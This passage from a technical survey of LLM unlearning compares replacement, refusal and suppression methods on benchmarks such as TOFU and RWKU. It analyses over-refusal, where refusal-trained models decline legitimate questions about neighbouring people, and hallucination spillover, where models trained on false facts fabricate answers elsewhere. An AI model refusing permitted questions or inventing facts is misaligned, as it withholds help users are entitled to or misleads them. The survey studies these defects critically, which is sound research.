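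DPO-CF uses this loss with passages. The prompt asks the model to describe the person to be forgotten, the preferred reply is a false passage, and the rejected reply is the description the original model gave. Jin and colleagues used DPO-CF as one of the baselines for RWKU, the benchmark about 200 famous people. DPO-Rej is identical except that the preferred reply is a refusal.

### Why AltPO gives several alternatives

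In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) apply the DPO loss to single questions and add an ordinary retain term. Their method, AltPO, shows the model a forget-set question with its true answer and asks it to write another answer with different but plausible facts. They prefer this to a fixed refusal because a reply in the model's own style requires smaller weight changes, which makes training more stable.

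They generate five alternatives for each question. A model trained on one false answer learns to give it confidently, which they consider a misinformation problem. Training on several conflicting answers should leave the model unsure, so that a separate filter could hold back its low-confidence replies. To test the first half of this idea, they varied the number of alternatives on the TOFU task of forgetting 20 authors, using Llama 2 7B. They measured self-confidence, the probability the model assigned to its own replies on the forget set, and forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained model. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test finds no significant difference between the two models.

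| Model | Alternatives per question | Forget quality | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | none | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.99 |
| Retrained model | none | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| AltPO | 1 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| AltPO | 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| AltPO | 5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| AltPO | 10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Confidence falls steadily as the number of alternatives rises. With five alternatives, the AltPO model's confidence in its invented answers is 0.78. This is still high, but a little lower than the 0.89 of the retrained model, which was never trained on the authors and usually makes up its answers to these questions. A filter could use this lower confidence only if the model's confidence in true answers stayed clearly higher, and Mekala and colleagues did not test a filter.

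The alternative answers also vary less than a count of five suggests. For the question about the jobs of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, the published list gives her father's job as florist, chef, dentist and audiologist, and the answer with the chef appears twice. In the sample reply from an AltPO-trained model, her father is a well-known actor and her mother is a military officer, and neither job is on the list. One reply is weak evidence, but it suggests that the training taught the model to invent jobs for these parents rather than to give a particular pair of jobs.

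Another experiment by Mekala and colleagues explains why methods such as CFT, which don't penalize the old answer, forget so little. When they trained on the alternative answers alone, with the ordinary loss, forget quality was 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, compared with 0.74 for full AltPO. The model had learned new answers, but the statistical test could still easily detect the old ones in its probabilities. They note that this simplified version closely matches the approach of Eldan and Russinovich.

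Mekala and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini judge whether replies on the forget set were coherent and consistent with the question. On the same task, AltPO scored 0.86 and NPO, which often produced gibberish, scored 0.20. The judge's instructions treat plausible inventions and polite refusals as equally acceptable, so the score measures fluency but not truthfulness.

### Rewriting the reasoning as well

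Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and it can reveal the old fact even if the final answer does not. Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, therefore replace both. They have the model write a false answer, then reason backwards to write a chain of thought that leads to that answer without using the forgotten knowledge.

Training starts with ordinary fine-tuning on these false traces, followed by rounds of preference training. In each round, the current model answers the forget-set questions again. Its new answers become the rejected examples, and the false traces remain the preferred ones. If the old fact reappears in a new form, the next round penalises that form too. The loss is SimPO, which is similar to DPO but doesn't need a copy of the original model for comparison.

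In a test on 260 questions about real people, half of them to be forgotten, CiPO cut DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on the forget half from 80% to 32%. The score for leaks in the model's reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.44, and accuracy on the retained half rose from 79% to 81%. These figures don't support the abstract's claim that CiPO removes the knowledge completely. A second model, built on Qwen3, gave similar results.

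The comparison with other methods on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with reasoning traces, probably makes CiPO look better than it is. NPO and all three refusal methods scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and about chance level on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. These methods had evidently wrecked the model, so they were easy to beat. Fine-tuning on the false traces alone barely made the model forget anything, which matches AltPO's result without the penalty. None of the tests measured whether CiPO makes a model invent more on other subjects.

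### Retain Cost

*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, published in May 2026, compares three replacement methods with suppression and refusal training on RWKU. The researchers call their extended version of the benchmark RWKU+. Its first new measure, Retain Cost, is the accuracy lost on retained knowledge divided by the accuracy lost on the forget set:

$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

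A cost of 0.5 means the model lost half a point of accuracy on retained questions for every point it lost on the questions it was supposed to forget. RWKU's retained questions are about neighbours, so the cost reflects damage to knowledge of neighbours more than damage to general knowledge. In the table, GA is gradient ascent and RT is refusal training with ordinary fine-tuning. The middle columns of each half give accuracy after unlearning.

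| Method | Family | Llama 3 8B: forget set | Llama 3 8B: retain set | Llama 3 8B: Retain Cost | Mistral 7B: forget set | Mistral 7B: retain set | Mistral 7B: Retain Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0.923 | 0.921 | | 0.799 | 0.825 | |
| GA | Suppression | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.263 | 0.584 | 0.45 |
| NPO | Suppression | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.454 | 0.650 | 0.51 |
| RT | Refusal | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.298 | 0.574 | 0.50 |
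| DPO-Rej | Refusal | 0.452 | 0.689 | 0.54 | 0.556 | 0.684 | 0.58 |
| AltPO | Replacement | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.281 | 0.455 | 0.71 |
| DPO-CF | Replacement | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.92 | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.91 |
| CFT | Replacement | 0.624 | 0.532 | 1.30 | 0.651 | 0.590 | 1.60 |

After CFT, the Llama model answered 62% of the questions about the people it was meant to forget but only 53% of the questions about their neighbours, the opposite of what a developer wants. The researchers' conclusion that replacement methods have several times the side effects of the others holds only for some pairs of methods. CFT's 1.30 is more than four times GA's 0.28, but AltPO's 0.61 is much closer to refusal training's 0.44 than to CFT's score. AltPO also forgot more than any other method on Llama. The three replacement methods differ more from each other than the best of them differs from refusal training.

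The DPO-Rej row of the Llama results is inconsistent. The paper reports losses of 0.477 on the forget set and 0.255 on the retain set, which give the cost of 0.54. Subtracting that row's accuracies from the original model's gives losses of 0.471 and 0.232, and a cost of 0.49. The order of the methods is the same either way.

A single ratio also depends on how hard each method trained. All methods ran with one random seed, and the study doesn't trace how their side effects change as training continues. RWKU accuracy also doesn't show whether a model invented an answer or refused. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) used reinforcement learning with four different rewards to make a 3-billion-parameter model unlearn. All four lowered the overlap with the true answers on RWKU, but the resulting models ranged from ones that gave broad answers with little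 leakage to ones that refused nearly everything.

### Contradictory false facts

The RWKU+ paper traces part of the harm to the training texts. If a language model writes each false passage separately, one may give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo, which the paper calls explicit knowledge conflict. In an implicit conflict, no two passages contradict each other directly, but their claims can't all be true. For example, one passage may change King's father and another his grandfather, leaving an inconsistent family tree.

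They looked for the effect in the gradients. For each passage, they computed the direction in which training on it would push the weights of Llama 3 8B, then compared the directions in pairs using cosine similarity. This is 1 when two passages push the same way, 0 when their directions are unrelated, and negative when they oppose each other, so training on one partly undoes training on the other. Nearly half of the pairs of false passages had negative similarity, compared with under 10% of the pairs of true passages about the same person.

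To test whether the contradictions matter, they built a version of CFT without them. A language model first extracted the person's attributes, such as birthplace, education and family, and changed them together so that they stayed consistent (a birthplace of Beijing required China as the country). It then wrote 500 passages from this one false profile, and a pattern search rejected any passage that departed from it. The average cosine similarity rose to 0.694 and negative pairs almost disappeared. Some of that rise may have come from 500 passages repeating the same few facts.

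The researchers then mixed consistent and ordinary false passages in different proportions and trained Llama 3 on each mixture. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation from the accuracies of the resulting models and the original model's 0.923 and 0.921.

| Share of consistent passages | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | TriviaQA score | Retain Cost (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
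| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.475 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.484 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.476 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.482 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.478 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.441 | 0.65 |

With only consistent passages, the model forgot considerably more, and its accuracy on retained questions was about the same as with only ordinary passages. The researchers infer that even a small share of contradictory passages spoils the result, since forgetting improved only when 100% of the passages were consistent. Retain Cost changed more gradually, and retained answers had already partly recovered at 90%.

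Consistency did not repair the damage to neighbours. The model still answered only 57% of the retained questions, down from 92% before unlearning, and its score on TriviaQA, a general trivia test, was the lowest of the six runs. Its cost of 0.65 was about level with AltPO's and more than twice GA's.

The first row of the table is a further reason for caution. It uses ordinary CFT on contradictory passages, as in the main comparison, yet the cost is 0.80 in this table and 1.30 in the earlier one. The paper doesn't explain this difference of 0.50, which may come from the training settings or the passages. Removing every contradiction lowered the cost by only another 0.15.

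AltPO also complicates the explanation. Its five alternatives deliberately contradict each other, which is explicit conflict under the RWKU+ definition, yet AltPO had the lowest cost of the three replacement methods. The researchers measured gradients only for CFT passages, so we can't tell from their data whether AltPO's short answers conflict less or whether the penalty on the old answer offsets the conflict. DPO-CF also penalizes the old answer, and its cost was 0.92.

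### Hallucination spillover

The second problem is hallucination spillover, in which a model trained on falsehoods may learn to produce them on other subjects. The RWKU+ paper compares this with over-abstention after refusal training.

Hallucination Cost divides the fall in a model's non-hallucination rate on HaluEval by the accuracy the model lost on the forget set. A negative value means that the rate improved.

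| Method | Llama 3 8B: non-hallucination rate | Llama 3 8B: Hallucination Cost | Mistral 7B: non-hallucination rate | Mistral 7B: Hallucination Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | | 0.819 | |
| GA | 0.657 | 0.112 | 0.772 | 0.087 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.080 | 0.795 | 0.070 |
| RT | 0.851 | −0.352 | 0.764 | 0.110 |
| DPO-Rej | 0.918 | −0.439 | 0.715 | 0.428 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.395 | 0.566 | 0.488 |
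| DPO-CF | 0.449 | 0.499 | 0.335 | 0.970 |
| CFT | 0.382 | 1.235 | 0.706 | 0.769 |

After replacement training, the hallucination rate rose most for DPO-CF on Mistral, from 18% to 67%. The reported Llama costs for DPO-CF and CFT don't match the values calculated from the paper's own figures, about 0.47 and 1.09, but both remain the highest in their column.

Refusal training appears to reduce hallucination in Llama, but the researchers attribute this to over-abstention, because a model that declines more questions has fewer chances to hallucinate. On Mistral, DPO-Rej lowered the non-hallucination rate by 0.104, almost as much as CFT's 0.113. The paper's claim that suppression and refusal generally don't increase hallucination therefore holds better for Llama than for Mistral. The ratio can also mislead here. CFT's ratio on Mistral is high mainly because it forgot so little, while DPO-CF, which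 forgot far more, lowered the non-hallucination rate by over four times as much.

A model that has lost knowledge will also get more answers wrong, so the rise in hallucination could come from that loss alone. The paper's figures allow a rough check. On both models, GA and NPO lowered the non-hallucination rate by at most 0.40 points for every point of retained accuracy lost, while the replacement methods lowered it by between 0.48 and 1.07 points. Replacement training thus increased hallucination by more than the loss of neighbouring knowledge would explain, which supports the researchers' view that the models picked up a habit of fabricating answers. The gap is narrow on Llama, where GA's figure is 0.40 and DPO-CF's is 0.51.

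The researchers did not run HaluEval on the contradiction-free version of CFT. There is little reason to expect this version to help, because a consistent false biography still trains the model to state falsehoods. It also takes more work than refusal training, since a language model has to write and check the passages for every person. Training then took about 10 minutes per person on the study's hardware, compared with about 2 minutes for refusal training.

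The researchers argue that spillover is a worse defect than over-abstention in a deployed model. They say extra fine-tuning on unrelated questions can partly undo excessive refusals, whereas developers usually need a great deal of further training for even small gains in truthfulness. They base this on general experience with post-training and did not try to repair either defect.

Mekala and colleagues had already seen the problem in RWKU's DPO baseline, which they say encouraged the model to hallucinate about people it wasn't meant to forget. Their remedy is the retain term. With it, AltPO left TOFU's score for general usefulness at 0.62, the same as before unlearning, but that score includes no broad hallucination test like HaluEval. The RWKU+ paper describes using multiple alternatives in its AltPO runs but doesn't mention a retain term, so AltPO's poor HaluEval results there may come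 from running it without the one safeguard its designers added against spillover.

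## Training the model to say "I don't know", and how refusal spreads

Refusal training avoids the main defect of replacement training, because "I don't know" is not a false statement about anybody. However, the model also begins to decline questions it should answer. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the usual retain terms and propose a new term that preserves most, but not all, of the neighbouring knowledge.

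### Two ways to train a refusal

The simplest method keeps the questions in the forget set and swaps each answer for a refusal drawn at random from a list of 100, all variants of "I don't know". The model then trains on the new pairs with the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f,\; y'\sim D_{\text{IDK}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

D_IDK is the list of refusals, and p_θ(y′ | x) is the probability that the model gives refusal y′ after question x. The old answer does not appear in the formula, so training lowers its probability only where it raises the refusal's. Researchers call the method IDK, or IDK+GD when they add ordinary training on the retain set.

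The other method uses the DPO loss from replacement training, with a refusal as the preferred reply and the old answer as the rejected one. That loss also falls when only the old answer becomes less likely, so DPO can reduce it without producing many refusals. After Yuan and colleagues used DPO on two TOFU authors, the model's replies still had a ROUGE overlap of 0.36 with the old answers, compared with 0.01 after IDK.

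Both methods need a forget set made of questions. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) notes that refusals don't fit data such as WMDP's, where the material to forget is running text.

### Why refusal spreads

A TOFU question about a forgotten author differs from one about a remaining author in little more than the name, so training the model to refuse the first also makes it more likely to refuse the second. Yuan and colleagues point out that the usual retain terms don't counter this directly. These terms train the model to keep giving the old answer a high probability, but they don't include the refusal.

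This omission would matter little if the retain term held the probability of the first word of every right answer near 1, because the probabilities of all possible first words sum to one and almost none would be left for a refusal. In practice, the probability of the right answer can look healthy while the model refuses almost everything. After IDK+GD on ten TOFU authors, the model gave the words of the true answers about retained authors an average probability of 0.74, but its replies had a ROUGE of 0.01. In a later test on real people, the average probability of true answers about neighbours rose slightly, from 0.34 to 0.36, while ROUGE fell from 0.78 to almost zero.

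This is probably because a refusal only has to be more likely than the true answer at the first word. Suppose a true answer has 20 words, and the model gives the first one a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.95. The average is high, at 0.90. But when the model writes its own reply, it opens with "I'm" or "Sorry" and never reaches the 19 words it would have predicted well.

Refusal spread to similar questions before distant ones. After IDK+GD on two TOFU authors, ROUGE was 0.47 on the retained authors and 0.87 on both real authors and world facts. After ten authors, it was 0.01 or lower on all three sets, and the model no longer answered even easy questions, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. The ten-author run also made about five times as many weight updates, because every run made five passes over its forget set. Longer training may therefore explain the collapse just as well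 as the number of authors does.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) examines the first steps of training. If the next word of the refusal has probability q, the ordinary loss pushes on the model's raw output scores with a total strength of 2(1 − q). An unmodified model gives refusals to these questions a tiny probability, so the push starts near its maximum of 2. A retain term that compares the model with its original self starts at zero because the model has not changed yet. The early updates therefore change the model a great deal, and the retain term does not counter them. In the paper's runs, the model's general usefulness dropped at this stage and did not recover.

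Their method, JensUn, replaces both terms with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Its push on the output scores is:

$$q\,(1-q)\,\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

At q = 0.001 this is about 0.007, against 1.998 for the ordinary loss. The forget term therefore starts gently, which gives the retain term time to respond but also makes forgetting slow to start. Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to reply "No idea" and found that it kept most of its usefulness but answered none of the forget-set questions correctly in any of the phrasings they tried. This supports their account of early damage, although the usefulness score measures the quality of general replies, not the number of refusals.

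### Refusing what the model knows

Developers also train models to abstain to stop them guessing. In this case, they put the refusal labels on questions that the model gets wrong. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), for example, divides questions into those that the initial model answers correctly and those it doesn't, and trains the model to abstain only on the latter.

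Unlearning, unlike ordinary abstention training, puts the "I don't know" labels on questions the model can answer. A forget set normally contains things the model knows, since there would otherwise be nothing to forget. *Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) deliberately included only people about whom Llama 3 8B answered at least 80% of the questions correctly. A model trained on such a set can't learn to refuse when unsure, because it is rarely unsure about these questions. It has to pick up some other cue, such as the person's name, the subject or the form of the question, and of these only the name separates the forget set from its neighbours.

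Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how much the placement of refusal labels matters. They used Llama 2 7B and TriviaQA. To measure how unfamiliar each question was, they sampled 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned it on three versions of the same data:

- With true answers to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
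- With "I don't know" as the label for the unfamiliar questions, it answered most familiar questions correctly and declined more often as questions became less familiar.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed without regard to familiarity, its rate of refusal did not depend on familiarity.

They explain this as a fallback. Fine-tuning can't teach the model what links an unfamiliar question to its answer, so the model lowers its loss by learning which replies are common for such questions and giving those replies to unfamiliar questions in general. A multiple-choice test supported this explanation. When the answers to unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, the model split its probability between B and C on unfamiliar test questions.

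The experiment shows that a model learns to refuse the questions it can't answer only if the training data pair refusals with such questions. Including many refusals is not enough. The experiment does not reproduce unlearning, because a forget set puts refusals only on familiar questions, and Kang and colleagues never tested that. Their third version comes closest. Their test questions also came from the same source as the training questions, so the results can't show how far refusals about one person spread to questions about another.

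Even when models are trained to abstain on questions they get wrong, they can become too cautious or keep guessing too often, according to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026).

A September 2026 result suggests that refusals need not spread widely. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, replaced 2.5% of the replies in a fine-tuning set with abstentions and trained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The models abstained more on questions with no known answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. The effect was larger when they chose the replies by estimated influence on abstention than when they chose them at random, and they report that it stayed concentrated on related behaviour. Unlearning runs commonly pair each forget-set example with one retain example, so half of the training examples are refusals, compared with 2.5% here. This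 difference may explain much of why refusals spread more after unlearning, though nobody has varied the proportion in a direct comparison.

### The answer preservation loss

Yuan and colleagues argue that the retain term for refusal training has to do two things on each retained question: keep the answer likely and keep the refusal unlikely. Their answer preservation (AP) loss compares the two directly. For a retained question x with right answer y and a random refusal y′, it is:

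$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The second form follows from the definition of σ. The loss is close to zero while the answer is much more likely than the refusal, and it grows as the refusal catches up. The formula resembles DPO but does not need a copy of the original model. Differentiating it with respect to the weights gives:

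$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}} = W\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log p_\theta(y'\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big), \qquad W = \frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient, so each update makes the refusal less likely and the answer more likely. W sets the strength of both effects. It depends on how many times more likely the answer is than the refusal:

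| Answer's probability ÷ refusal's probability | W with β = 1 | W with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | about 10⁻³⁰ | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.999 | 0.67 |

With β = 1, the AP loss has almost no effect until the refusal is nearly as likely as the answer. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.1, so the protection starts much earlier. The lower value makes sense because a reply's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so a familiar answer can be vastly more likely than an unexpected refusal. IDK+AP combines the AP loss with the IDK loss.

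### Model Utility and Forget Efficacy

Yuan and colleagues report their results as two scores between 0 and 1, with higher values better on both. Model Utility combines six measurements on knowledge that the model should keep:

- ROUGE overlap with the true answer.
- The average probability of the true answer's words.
- The truth ratio, which compares the probability of wrong answers with that of a reworded right answer.
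- Token entropy, which falls when the model repeats itself.
- The similarity in meaning between the replies before and after unlearning.
- The entailment score, the share of replies that a separate language model judges factually consistent with the reference.

The score is the harmonic mean of these numbers, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Forget Efficacy is 1 minus the ordinary average of the same measurements on the forget set, excluding token entropy.

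A model that declines every question has an entailment score of zero, and because Model Utility is a harmonic mean, its Model Utility is also zero, however much it still knows. The same model gets a perfect score for token entropy, because a short refusal doesn't repeat words. Forget Efficacy is lower when a refusal leaves the old answer probable, which is one sign that the refusal only masks the knowledge.

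On TOFU, Model Utility also covers the questions about real authors and world facts. The results are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model:

| Method | Two authors: Model Utility | Two authors: Forget Efficacy | Ten authors: Model Utility | Ten authors: Forget Efficacy | Twenty authors: Model Utility | Twenty authors: Forget Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDK+GD | 0.671 | 0.770 | 0.000 | 0.795 | 0.058 | 0.760 |
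| DPO+GD | 0.756 | 0.534 | 0.000 | 0.824 | 0.000 | 0.804 |
| IDK+AP | 0.758 | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.743 |
| DPO+AP | 0.759 | 0.473 | 0.717 | 0.546 | 0.699 | 0.538 |

The AP loss prevents the collapse with either forget term, but DPO+AP forgets much less than IDK+AP. IDK+AP's Model Utility stays steady, but it does not reflect some of the damage: the entailment score on the retained authors was 0.92 after forgetting two authors, 0.65 after ten and 0.63 after twenty. For the retained authors, a reply counts only if the reference answer supports all of it, so after twenty authors were forgotten, more than a third of the replies either declined to answer or contained something the reference did not support.

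### The test on real people

TOFU's fictitious authors are easy to isolate, so Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with real people whom Llama 3 8B already knew well. They chose three groups of 20 people from the collection by Liu and colleagues. The first was the forget set, the second was the retain set, and the third, which the model did not see during unlearning, was used to measure Model Utility. The table shows the refusal methods, including DPO+KL, whose retain term penalises changes in the model's predictions. The last four columns give accuracy on general tests.

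| Method | Model Utility (neighbours) | Forget Efficacy | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.6145 | 0.3040 | 0.5108 | 0.3611 | 0.7551 | 0.6384 |
| IDK+GD | 0.0000 | 0.8210 | 0.2477 | 0.3244 | 0.7453 | 0.6248 |
| DPO+GD | 0.0000 | 0.8574 | 0.0856 | 0.3182 | 0.7248 | 0.6216 |
| DPO+KL | 0.0000 | 0.8624 | 0.0804 | 0.3146 | 0.7218 | 0.6200 |
| IDK+AP | 0.5311 | 0.8244 | 0.3360 | 0.2705 | 0.7324 | 0.6204 |

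All three methods with an ordinary retain term refused almost every question about the neighbours. Their scores on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on the multiple-choice exam MMLU barely changed, so a developer who checked only those two tests would have missed the failure. The failure did show up on TriviaQA, and Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because its short questions and answers look too much like the forget set.

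IDK+AP kept most of its Model Utility but lost about a third of its accuracy on TriviaQA, from 0.5108 to 0.3360. Its entailment score on the neighbours fell from 0.63 to 0.44. It also did worse than the other refusal methods on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to popular misconceptions. The version used here is multiple choice, so the model can't decline to answer, and excess refusal does not explain the lower score.

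Much of the wider damage seems to come from retraining all of the model's weights. Yuan and colleagues also ran the methods with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. IDK+AP then scored 0.4706 on TriviaQA and 0.3623 on TruthfulQA, close to the original model, and its Model Utility was 0.5349. IDK+GD kept TriviaQA at 0.4628 with LoRA, but its Model Utility was still zero. LoRA limited its refusals to questions about people, but the model did not learn which people to refuse questions about.

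Ordinary training on the retain set alone, again with LoRA, lowered Model Utility to 0.4820, below IDK+AP's 0.5349. The gap between IDK+AP and the original model may therefore come more from fine-tuning on data about 20 people than from any remaining tendency to refuse.

### Repeated requests

Deletion requests arrive over time, and each one leaves less data to retain. Yuan and colleagues simulated this on TOFU by making the model forget 20 of the 200 authors in each of nine successive rounds, until only 20 remained. IDK+AP performed well at first, but its Model Utility fell to near zero over the last few rounds.

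ROUGE and entailment on the retain set, which covers the remaining authors, stayed stable throughout. The model's general knowledge declined, as shown by its answers about real authors and the world. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the weight W explains this decline. With few retained examples left, the model comes to give their answers a far higher probability than any refusal, so W shrinks and the AP loss stops counteracting refusal in general.

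To test a remedy, they topped up the retain set with examples from Alpaca, an unrelated set of general instructions, so that it never fell below 2,000 examples. This largely prevented the decline in the last rounds. It is only a partial remedy because the developer has to choose the extra data, and they don't settle how to choose it well. The experiment also doesn't confirm the explanation based on W, because more varied training data would help a model keep its general knowledge whether or not W caused the loss.

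### Putting the name in the refusal

To give the model the missing cue, Liu and colleagues used 100 refusal templates that name the person, such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about" followed by the name. They also made extra training questions by taking a question about one person and asking it about another. For example, a question about the nationality of the poet Robert Burns becomes one about Darrell Hammond, who is in the forget set, and its label is a refusal that names him. For people in the retain set, the label is the original model's reply to the borrowed question. Nobody checks those replies, so the procedure can also reinforce the model's existing guesses.

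They tested the method on Llama 3 8B with 466 people, a tenth of them in the forget set. They trained the model on half the questions about each person and scored it on the other half. The Forget Score is the percentage of its original accuracy that the model lost on the forget set, and the Retain Score is the percentage it kept on the retain set.

| Forget term | Retain term | Forget Score | Retain Score |
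|---|---|---|---|
| IDK | None | 96.46 | 3.16 |
| IDK | GD | 89.65 | 60.58 |
| IDK | KL | 96.21 | 52.01 |
| DPO with refusals | GD | 32.07 | 81.37 |
| Name-aware refusal | None | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| Name-aware refusal | GD | 81.06 | 76.25 |
| Name-aware refusal | KL | 93.69 | 67.82 |

Naming the person in the refusal helps only when training also includes a retain term. Without one, the model lost almost all its accuracy on everyone else, so it had learned to refuse and copy the name from the question. Even the better combinations lost about a quarter to a third of the accuracy on people who had not asked to be forgotten. The extra questions contributed less than the wording of the refusal, since the version with the KL term still kept 63.82% on the retain set without them.

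DPO hardly made the model forget here, but Yuan and colleagues found that the same loss with the same kind of retain term made the same model refuse questions about everyone. The runs differed in the number of people and the breadth of the retain set, and Yuan and colleagues tuned the learning rate and training length for each method. Since the results differed this much, a single table should not be read as a ranking of methods.

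The size of the request mattered too. When the forget set was only 1% of the people, about five of them, IDK with the KL term kept 22.89% of the accuracy on the other people, and name-aware refusals kept 28.46%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to their setup, which used equal numbers of retain and forget examples in each pass, so a small request also meant little retain data. On TOFU, however, the smallest request did the least damage. A developer handling one person's request should therefore set the amount of retain data separately from the size of the forget set.

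Name-aware refusals also conflict with two aims a developer may have. "Sorry, I'm unable to discuss Darrell Hammond" reveals that someone has singled him out, and it doesn't indicate whether the model knows anything about him. The protection is also all or nothing, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so the model refuses to give his nationality as well as private information.

### Over-abstention in later measurements

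Over-abstention still appears in tests from 2026. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* reports a Retain Cost for refusal training between those of suppression and most replacement methods. The losses on retained knowledge occur mainly on question-and-answer items, which the paper attributes to refusals that generalise to unrelated questions. This fits the pattern of models failing trivia and neighbour questions while holding up on other tests.

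*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* reran IDK+AP on the task of forgetting 20 TOFU authors. Model Utility was 0.742, close to the 0.747 Yuan and colleagues reported, but Forget Efficacy was 0.613 instead of their 0.743. The result for retained knowledge therefore replicated better than the result for forgetting. Adding attention smoothing, which does not itself train refusals, raised Forget Efficacy above 0.80, with Model Utility above 0.75.

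Neither Model Utility nor Forget Efficacy separates refusals from wrong answers, so the rerun doesn't show how often the model declined questions about the authors it should still know.

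## Suppressing the old answer, and overconfident wrong answers

Suppression lowers the probability of the old answer, or disrupts the processing that leads to it, but doesn't teach the model to refuse or to state a falsehood instead. The model then gives whichever reply is now most likely. In tests, that reply is often wrong, and the model often gives it with high confidence.

### Gradient ascent

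Gradient ascent (GA) is ordinary training run backwards. Ordinary training makes the loss −log p smaller, where p is the probability of the right answer. GA makes it larger on the forget set, which is the same as minimising:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\sim D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y_f\mid x)\big]$$

This objective has no lower bound. Cutting a word's probability from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the ordinary loss from 0.7 to 3.0, and cutting it to 0.0005 raises the loss to 7.6. GA therefore keeps changing the model long after the model has stopped giving the old answer, so the developer has to decide when to end training.

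A retain term limits the damage but doesn't always prevent it. Yuan and colleagues combined GA with ordinary training on the retain set (GA+GD) to make a model forget ten TOFU authors. When they asked the model where the Eiffel Tower is, it answered Paris, France, and then repeated the word "work" over and over. The reply has a perfect ROUGE score because it contains the right answer.

### How confidence lands on a wrong answer

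Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.70 and two wrong answers 0.25 and 0.05. If unlearning removes the right answer and keeps the wrong answers in the same proportion, the probability of the likelier wrong answer rises to 0.25 / 0.30, or 0.83. Entropy, which is lower when the model is more confident, falls from 0.75 to 0.45 nats.

| State of the model | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Other wrong answer | Entropy (nats) |
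|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Right answer removed, the rest rescaled | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| After five GA steps | 0.007 | 0.978 | 0.015 | 0.12 |

The model assigned 70% confidence to a true answer and now assigns 83% to a false one. A filter that holds back low-confidence replies would let the false answer through.

GA makes this worse than simple rescaling, as the last row shows. If training could adjust the three raw scores directly, each step of size η would lower the right answer's score by η(1 − p) and raise every other answer's score by η times that answer's probability. In the first step, the answer at 0.25 gains five times as much as the answer at 0.05, and the gap widens with every step. With η set to 1, the best wrong answer reaches 0.978 after five steps. In a real model, all the scores depend on shared weights, so they wouldn't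 change this neatly, but *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* also finds that lost probability tends to move to replies that were already likely.

The effect depends on one wrong answer already being much more probable than the others. If the right answer has probability 0.70 and thirty wrong answers have 0.01 each, removing the right one leaves thirty equally likely answers, and entropy rises from 1.63 to 3.40 nats. Overconfidence is therefore more likely on questions with one especially plausible wrong answer, such as a better-known person with a similar name.

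### Negative preference optimisation

NPO slows GA down as forgetting proceeds. It keeps a copy of the original model, called the reference, and compares the old answer's current probability with its probability in that copy:

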